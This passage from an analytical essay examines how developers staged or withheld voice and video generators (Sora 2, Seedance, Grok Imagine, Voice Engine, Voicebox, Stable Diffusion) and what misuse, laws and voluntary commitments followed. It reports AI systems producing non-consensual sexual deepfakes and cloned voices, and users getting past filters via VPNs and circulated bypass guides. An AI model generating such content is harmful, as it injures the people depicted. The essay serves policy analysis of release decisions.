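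The paywall was a weak response because Grok Imagine had produced nude celebrity videos when only subscribers could use it. A subscription can still help a company identify an abuser and may put off casual users. The January 14 measures addressed the abuse more directly. X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", including for subscribers.

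X also said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear where this was illegal. Storey, in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue*, pointed out that people might get around the block with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country. Like other regional limits, the block also did little for victims, because users outside the blocked regions could still edit their pictures.

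The restrictions did not end the problem. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported on a Wired investigation that had found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok.com, including some of celebrities and a US politician. Guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating publicly. Clubic's summary did not separate images from videos, so it is weak evidence about Imagine's video mode. Dozens of files on one website also cannot be compared directly with CCDH's estimate for all of X.

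Ofcom is investigating how X prepared, which the studies of Grok's output could not settle. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) listed the duties at issue, including a duty to update the risk assessment before making a significant change to the service. Vergnolle wrote that X's three risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act had never assessed Grok. If so, X added an image generator to a social network without examining the combination in the reports meant for such risks.

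Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reported on 14 October that the regulator was narrowing the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had made no finding that X broke the law. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom had determined in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. The investigation may therefore reveal what X did before the launch, but much less about how xAI tested the model.

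### What the preparations covered and missed

The disputes over King, Cranston and Disney's characters all fell outside the six categories for which OpenAI had published Sora 2's test scores. This may be because the filters worked well where OpenAI had tested them, or because estates and studios were better able to get attention than other victims.

| Harm reported after launch | Known preparation | Assessment |
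|---|---|---|
| Living actors in Sora videos | A ban, and red-teaming on the use of likenesses | Foreseen, but the safeguards failed |
| Dead public figures in Sora videos | No separate score; Sora allowed historical figures | Probably accepted, then restricted |
| Studio characters in Sora videos | Notice to studios and an opt-out | Foreseen and accepted |
| False news made with Sora | A test for political persuasion, plus watermarks and metadata | Partly covered; OpenAI acknowledged the remaining risk |
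| A real voice from a photograph in Seedance | Not publicly known | Probably missed |
| Film stars and characters in Seedance | Not publicly known | Easy to foresee after the dispute over Sora |
| Nude celebrity videos from Grok Imagine | A setting for sexual content; tests not publicly known | Easy to foresee from the product's design |
| Undressed images of real people on X | Tests not publicly known | Easy to foresee after the reports about Imagine's videos |

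Only the voice feature looks like a real surprise. It resembles GPT-4o's unexpected imitation of its users, which OpenAI's testers found before the public did. A company needs users with varied habits to find faults like this, and a small trial can help.

More red-teaming would probably have done little about Sora's use of film characters, because OpenAI already knew Sora could generate them and had to decide whether to ask permission first. xAI could have predicted without a large team of testers that a setting called Spicy would attract requests for nude celebrities. Both companies needed someone with the authority to delay the launch or remove the feature.

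The living actors are a harder case. OpenAI had a sensible rule and tested how users might get around it, but blocking names does not stop someone from describing an actor's appearance or best-known role. A stricter filter would also refuse more videos of invented people. Without a score for ordinary impersonation, outsiders cannot tell how OpenAI weighed preventing impersonation against allowing those videos.

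### Why three launches cannot settle whether staging works

All three companies staged their releases. OpenAI used invitations, ByteDance began with one country, and xAI started with subscribers and a waiting list. None of the cases shows what happens when a company releases a similar product to everyone at once, so ranking the companies from most careful (OpenAI) to least (xAI) would not establish that careful staging reduces harm.

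The companies' rules also differed, since OpenAI banned sexual videos of real people and xAI built a setting for sexual content. If Sora produced fewer such videos, the ban is a more obvious explanation than the invitations. Unlike Sora, Grok posted its edited images directly into public conversations on X, often where the person shown could see them.

The evidence of harm also differs for each product. CCDH estimated how many sexualised images Grok had posted. NewsGuard tested whether Sora would make certain false videos, but did not measure how many users asked for them. The evidence about Seedance is mostly famous clips and legal letters. To compare the products fairly, researchers would need the number of harmful outputs and the total number of outputs for each. For example, a service with 200 harmful clips among ten million has produced more harmful clips than one with 100 among one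 million, but its rate is only a fifth as high.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Sora's popularity fell as OpenAI tightened its rules, so a drop in complaints could reflect better safeguards or fewer users. CCDH's sample covered 11 days around the peak of the Grok scandal. A second sample from February, collected the same way, would have shown whether the January restrictions reduced the number of sexualised images on X.

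Developers could produce better evidence during a staged release. OpenAI could have chosen at random which invited users got a new feature first, then had outside reviewers compare the number of harmful videos per million made by users with and without it. That would measure the effect of the feature, but not whether the delay gave victims, studios or regulators time to prepare. To measure that, researchers would also need to record preparations during the delay, such as how many platforms had learned to detect the new videos before everyone could make them.

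## Limits on one developer's choice: rival products, open weights and law

A developer can withhold only its own model. If people can buy or download the same capability elsewhere, withholding it disadvantages honest users and may barely hinder criminals. The share of misuse that would have happened anyway was the hardest input to estimate in the decision rule for release, but voice cloning has now been around long enough for some dates to inform that estimate.

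### ElevenLabs in January 2023

Fraudsters could already use a rival voice-cloning service when OpenAI first described Voice Engine to the public in March 2024. ElevenLabs had opened a test version of its service in January 2023. According to the news site ForkLog, any registered user could clone a voice by uploading a sample longer than one minute.

Users of the internet forum 4chan began misusing the voice tool within days. AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) described many cloned celebrity voices uttering racist, sexist and homophobic slurs. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023) mentioned a fake Emma Watson reading *Mein Kampf* and a fake Bill Gates claiming that the COVID-19 vaccine causes AIDS.

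Reporters at The Verge easily did the same, making President Biden's voice announce an invasion of Russia (*4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech*, 2023). They also found guides on 4chan to collecting suitable recordings and getting around the limits on free use.

ElevenLabs said it could trace any clip to the user who had generated it. By 1 February it had announced that it would stop free users from creating custom voices, ban accounts reported for harmful content, and launch a tool to detect AI-generated audio. The first two measures needed no new technology, so the company could have had them in place from the start. A trial with a few hundred strangers would probably have shown why they were needed. None of these reports measured whether misuse fell afterwards.

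The Vice reporter who fooled a bank's voice check used an ElevenLabs clone of his own voice, according to *AI cloned voices take over YouTube Twitch and Spotify*. In 2024, while OpenAI was still planning its product, a GZERO Media writer paid $22 for a plan that included ElevenLabs' "professional voice cloning", according to *Hello yes this is Scott's AI voice speaking*.

A fraudster in 2024 therefore had little need for Voice Engine. It did need less recorded speech than the rival product, only 15 seconds. That difference hardly matters when the target is a president with thousands of hours of recordings, but it could matter for a private person who has posted one short video. Without quality scores from OpenAI, the two products can't be compared more closely.

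The episode also supports OpenAI's caution. ElevenLabs did roughly what OpenAI decided against, opening cloning to everyone with few checks, and the abuse started almost immediately.

### When open weights caught up with Voicebox

Meta did publish scores for Voicebox, the speech model it withheld in June 2023, which makes a comparison with open-weight models possible. The usual measure is speaker similarity, which uses the same kind of speaker embeddings as a spoken consent check. It is the cosine of the angle between the original sample's embedding, a, and the clone's, b:

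similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Two identical embeddings score 1. Two genuine recordings of the same person score less, because nobody sounds exactly the same twice.

*MaskGCT* (2024), a paper on a voice-cloning model of the same name, reports scores on English audiobook recordings for Voicebox and three open-weight models. The word error rate is the share of words that speech-recognition software gets wrong, so a lower rate means clearer speech.

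| System | Availability | Speaker similarity | Word error rate | Listeners' similarity rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine recordings | | 0.68 | 1.94% | 4.05 |
| Voicebox | Withheld since June 2023 | 0.64 | 2.03% | 3.80 |
| XTTS-v2 | Weights published in late 2023 | 0.51 | 4.20% | 3.02 |
| VoiceCraft | Weights published in March 2024 | 0.45 | 4.68% | 3.52 |
| MaskGCT | Weights published in October 2024 | 0.687 | 2.63% | 4.27 |

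The first two open models were clearly worse than Voicebox. MaskGCT, which anyone could download 16 months after Meta announced Voicebox, copied voices better than Voicebox, though its speech was slightly less clear. On this measure, Meta's decision to withhold Voicebox kept a better cloning tool from the public for those 16 months.

MaskGCT's developers ran the comparison themselves, probably on a small sample. *F5-TTS* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2024) lists the same Voicebox and MaskGCT scores for a test with only 40 samples.

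Chen and colleagues' own model, F5-TTS, also came out in October 2024 with open weights. It scored 0.66 for similarity, against 0.662 for Voicebox in Meta's tests, but the two tests used different recordings. Genuine speech scored 0.69 in the F5-TTS test and 0.754 in Meta's, so F5-TTS came closer to the score for genuine speech than Voicebox did. Chen and colleagues warned that a fair comparison was difficult because earlier researchers had not published their lists of samples.

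Withholding a model makes it harder for other developers to compare their own models with it. In *Voicebox* (2023), Meta's researchers left Microsoft's earlier VALL-E out of their listening tests because they could not get the model.

F5-TTS also took little computing power to train. Chen and colleagues, mostly from a Shanghai university, trained it on public recordings with eight graphics processors in a little over a week. Like Microsoft with VALL-E 2 four months earlier, they called their work purely a research project and warned that people could use it to fool voice identification. They wrote that watermarks and a detection model should be "imperative". Unlike Microsoft, which kept its model private, they released theirs to promote community development.

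By 2026, open models were competing with the leading commercial services. *MOSS-TTSD* (2026), which introduces an open model for spoken dialogue, reports an English voice-similarity score of 0.73 for the model, compared with 0.67 for ElevenLabs' v3 and 0.68 for a Google model. However, ElevenLabs' speech was clearer, and the open model's developers ran the test themselves.

Mistral, a French AI company, released the weights of a voice model for non-commercial use in March 2026 but withheld its ability to clone voices. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes the model, which can copy a voice from three seconds of audio. In Mistral's own test, listeners preferred its clones to those of ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of comparisons. According to *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, vLLM's guide to running the model, the public files lack the encoder that turns a recording into something the model can imitate, so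 users get a set of fixed voices instead.

Mistral also had a commercial reason to withhold the encoder. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* notes that customers could create custom voices only through the company's paid platform. Still, withholding one component is a useful option between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A skilled group might train a replacement encoder, but most people who want to fake a relative's voice could not.

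Such omissions may become easier to undo. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) describes how a small addition can let a model that generates video with sound clone voices. A developer that publishes a video model without voice cloning therefore cannot assume that nobody will add it later.

### Stable Diffusion's early leak

Staging can also fail if the developer loses control of the files. In 2022 Stability AI planned to publish the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion after a hosted trial, but Solaiman reports that they leaked after 12 days. The company published them officially that August, so the leak probably brought the release forward by a few weeks at most. But it meant the company could no longer postpone publication if the trial went badly.

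Stability AI's beta testing may not have covered the most serious problem, non-consensual intimate imagery. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found no report that the testing had included red-teaming for it. Anyone who downloaded the model could switch off its filter for sexual images.

A month after the official release, researchers published DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image generator what a particular person looks like from three to five photographs. Others soon built simple apps on these tools. The 12 days between the hosted trial and the model's publication were too short to anticipate these developments.

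OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 appeared four months before Stable Diffusion. OpenAI kept it on its own servers, removed sexual images from the training data and filtered both prompts and results. Some sexual content still got through, but Kamachee and colleagues knew of no evidence that people had used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make intimate images of particular individuals. Models derived from Stable Diffusion became standard tools for making such images.

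Solaiman doubts that a developer can reliably limit a downloadable model to chosen people. Researchers share files with colleagues, lend their login details or let others watch their screens. She still considers such limits a useful barrier. A developer could strengthen them by letting testers use the model only on the developer's own servers until it decides to publish the model.

### Open-weight video generators

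*Video Deepfake Abuse* examines whether video generators are repeating the history of image generators. Kamachee and colleagues identified ten popular families of open-weight video models in October 2025. They then counted how often each model's name appeared in searches of six Reddit forums, three of them sexual, and of Civitai, a site where people share modified models and their outputs.

Two model families, Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, together accounted for about 86% of the search results in the sexual forums but only 40% in the ordinary forums. On Civitai, Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the ordinary ones, so its share of the sexual videos mostly reflects its general popularity.

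The paper's best evidence that developers can influence misuse comes from three generations of Stable Diffusion.

| Version | Sexual images in the training data | Results for sexual images on Civitai | Sexual models per ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x, August 2022 | Little filtering | More than 179,000 | 0.49 |
| 2.x, November 2022 | Filtered out | 128 | 0.20 |
| XL, July 2023 | Not disclosed | At least 300,000 | 0.69 |

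The last column compares the modified versions that users built and shared. Kamachee and colleagues see a strong association between filtering the training data and less sexual use, but acknowledge that other changes to the models may have contributed.

The figures also partly support the objection that withholding achieves little. The number of sexual images fell by more than 99.9% between the first two versions, but the ratio in the last column by only about 60%. The ratios imply that users built about 930 ordinary models from version 2 and about 76,000 from version 1. People avoided version 2 for almost everything, and some complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists' styles. Version 1 remained available, so anyone who wanted sexual images could keep using it.

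Filtering clearly made one model less useful for abuse, but the comparison doesn't show that filtering reduced the total amount of abuse. The later success of the XL version suggests that a company can lose the benefit by reversing its decision.

Kamachee and colleagues also searched the ten video developers' technical reports for safeguards against non-consensual intimate imagery. None mentioned staged deployment, and none described further training to suppress sexual content or tests of what the model could do after a user had retrained it. Only Nvidia's report on Cosmos described red-teaming for sexual content. Alibaba's report on Wan covered the filtering of training data in one sentence. Five developers prohibited such imagery in their licences, which are very hard to enforce once people have downloaded a model.

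The researchers asked all ten developers for more information and received one short reply. They searched only English documents, and a company that reports nothing may still have tested its model or released it in stages. But these widely used models can depict real people, and their public documentation contains no evidence of the process that OpenAI and Google describe for theirs.

The evidence on misuse has similar gaps. Kamachee and colleagues counted all sexual content and assumed that the count was a reasonable guide to content made without consent. They searched English-language sites where content could be counted, so private groups are missing. Because they had so little information from developers, they could not directly link specific safeguards to specific amounts of harm. The subtitle's claim that company choices "predictably shape" misuse is stronger than this evidence supports.

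They also found, in November 2025, that Grok Imagine accounted for a smaller share of the sexual discussions than of the ordinary ones. Weeks later, Grok's image editing caused the scandal on X. Keeping the weights private gives a company the means to prevent abuse, but the company still has to use those means.

### What withholding can still achieve

The first reply to the objection is that delay gives banks, platforms and lawmakers time to prepare, but the evidence for this is weak. The 16 months between Voicebox and MaskGCT were too short for most legislation. Tennessee's law on cloned voices took effect in that period, but the US federal law on intimate deepfakes came seven months after it ended, and the EU's duty to mark AI-generated media nearly two years after. I have found no evidence that any bank dropped voice checks because OpenAI delayed Voice Engine. The postponed global launch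 of Seedance 2.0 is a better example, because film studios used the time to negotiate, but they had lawyers ready and only one company to pursue.

The argument that ease of use affects the amount of misuse has more support. Voice cloning existed in research laboratories before 2023, but 4chan filled with celebrity clones only when ElevenLabs put it on a simple website. Kamachee and colleagues describe the same pattern with images after Stable Diffusion and DreamBooth. They add that many of the people who make intimate deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up if the task takes an afternoon instead of a minute.

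They support this with research on piracy, which found that legal sales rose by 11% to 14% when search engines removed links to pirated content, even though determined users could still find the files. The comparison is imperfect, because a person who gives up on a pirated film can buy it, while someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful substitute. But the research shows that a barrier can change behaviour even when people can get around it.

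In May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, the website Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media called this a "major blow" to the makers of non-consensual AI pornography, but users then saved more than 5,000 of the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some remained for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. Nobody measured how many people stopped looking for the models during that time.

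A leading company's conduct may also set norms for others. Several voice-cloning companies now ask for spoken consent, as OpenAI proposed in 2024, and Mistral left cloning out of its public weights. But both practices also help companies avoid fraud claims or sell a service. Researchers seem more willing to copy a company's warnings than its limits on release. Chen and colleagues, for example, repeated Microsoft's warnings about VALL-E 2 almost word for word but published their model.

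Together, these replies justify withholding a product mainly when it would be easier to use, cheaper or noticeably better than what criminals already have. ElevenLabs had already made voice cloning cheap and easy, so the case for withholding Voice Engine in 2024 depended on its quality and the short audio sample it needed.

### Laws on likeness and AI-generated media

Governments have made some of these choices compulsory. The laws differ mainly in whether a developer must act before release or faces consequences only after someone has caused harm.

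| Law | Applies from | What it requires or forbids | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's deep synthesis rules | 10 January 2023 | Services that edit faces or voices must prompt users to obtain the person's consent, and providers of such tools must carry out a security assessment | Before and after release |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | 1 July 2024 | Liability for using a person's voice or likeness without permission, or supplying a tool made mainly for that purpose | After release |
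| Arkansas Act 827 | 2025 | The state can sue the developer of an image generator that lacked "reasonable safeguards" | After misuse |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | 19 May 2025; for platforms, 19 May 2026 | A crime to publish intimate images without consent, including deepfakes; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | After publication |
| EU AI Act, marking duty | 2 August 2026 | AI-generated audio, images, video and text must carry machine-readable marks | Before release |
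| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Large providers must add hidden marks to images, video and audio and offer a free detection tool | Before release |
| EU AI Act, new prohibition | 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | Before and after release |

The EU's marking duty, in Article 50 of the AI Act, has the widest reach. It requires output to be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marks must be effective and robust only as far as is technically feasible, so a watermark that sometimes fails may still comply. Systems already on the market received a short extension. The duty also applies to open-source software, much of which the Act otherwise exempts. A developer that publishes weights in the EU must therefore mark the output, even though a user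 with the files may be able to remove the marking step.

California's law applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. OpenAI announced its public check for watermarked speech on 31 July 2026, two days before the California and EU duties were due to take effect. The timing suggests the law influenced the decision at least as much as the argument for openness did. A 2025 amendment in California also addresses open models. From January 2027, sites that host models may not knowingly offer generators that leave out the required marks.

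The EU's new prohibition came in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The AI Act's prohibitions generally cover putting a system on the market as well as using it, so a company with a product like Grok Imagine has to consider before launch whether the product will undress real people. The difficult cases will be general video models whose users get around a serious but imperfect filter.

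The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to the person who publishes an image and the platform that hosts it, but places no requirements on the generator's developer. It covers only visual material, so it does not help someone whose voice a fraudster has cloned. The 48-hour limit for removal gives victims a right that does not depend on a company's goodwill, but a video can spread widely in that time.

Arkansas's law gives developers more reason to test their safeguards before release and keep the results, because they may have to defend those safeguards in court. The state can sue only after someone has used the generator to make a deepfake, and the law covers image generation but not voices.

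Tennessee's law covers voices, but its provision on tools applies only if a tool's "primary purpose or function" is to produce someone's likeness or voice without permission. An undressing app fits that description well. A general voice generator with many honest customers would probably fall outside the provision, leaving the person who misused it liable.

China's rules come closest to requiring the kind of review that other companies carry out voluntarily. But a provider may do the security assessment itself or hire a professional body, and it does not have to consult actors, banks or victims' groups. ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 under these rules, and the feature that inferred a man's voice from his photograph still reached the public.

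None of the laws in the table requires outside consultation or external red-teaming before a company releases a voice or video model. The AI Act does require adversarial testing for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's guidelines treat large text-to-video models as potentially general-purpose, so a very large one could be covered. A voice-cloning model almost certainly would not be, because a model can learn to imitate a person's voice with far less computing. Eight processors of the kind that trained F5-TTS, running at full speed for a week, could perform only about 1.5 × 10²¹ calculations, less than a six-thousandth of the threshold.

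### Voluntary commitments

In July 2023, before most of these laws took effect, seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made similar voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to have staff and outsiders red-team their models before release, and to add watermarks or other provenance signals to AI-generated sound and pictures. The commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the best ones then available, so a specialised voice-cloning model could fall outside them.

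In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had disclosed. On average, companies earned just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest. Because the scores measure disclosure, a company that tested thoroughly without disclosing it would score badly. OpenAI's external red-teaming of GPT-4o and Sora is consistent with the promise, but also with OpenAI's earlier practice.

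Twenty companies, including ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024 to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The accord set no numerical targets and gave no outside body the power to check compliance. Six weeks after signing, OpenAI cited the election year when it explained its caution over Voice Engine, and ElevenLabs has blocked the cloning of candidates' voices. Both actions are consistent with the accord, but the fake Biden call in New Hampshire had already given the companies a reason to act.

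Partnership on AI, a non-profit of companies and civil-society groups, had published a framework for synthetic media a year earlier. It asks developers to obtain consent, disclose when media is synthetic and discourage harmful uses. OpenAI and TikTok were among its first supporters. Supporters contribute public case studies of how they apply the framework. Outsiders can examine these, but each company chooses which case to write about.
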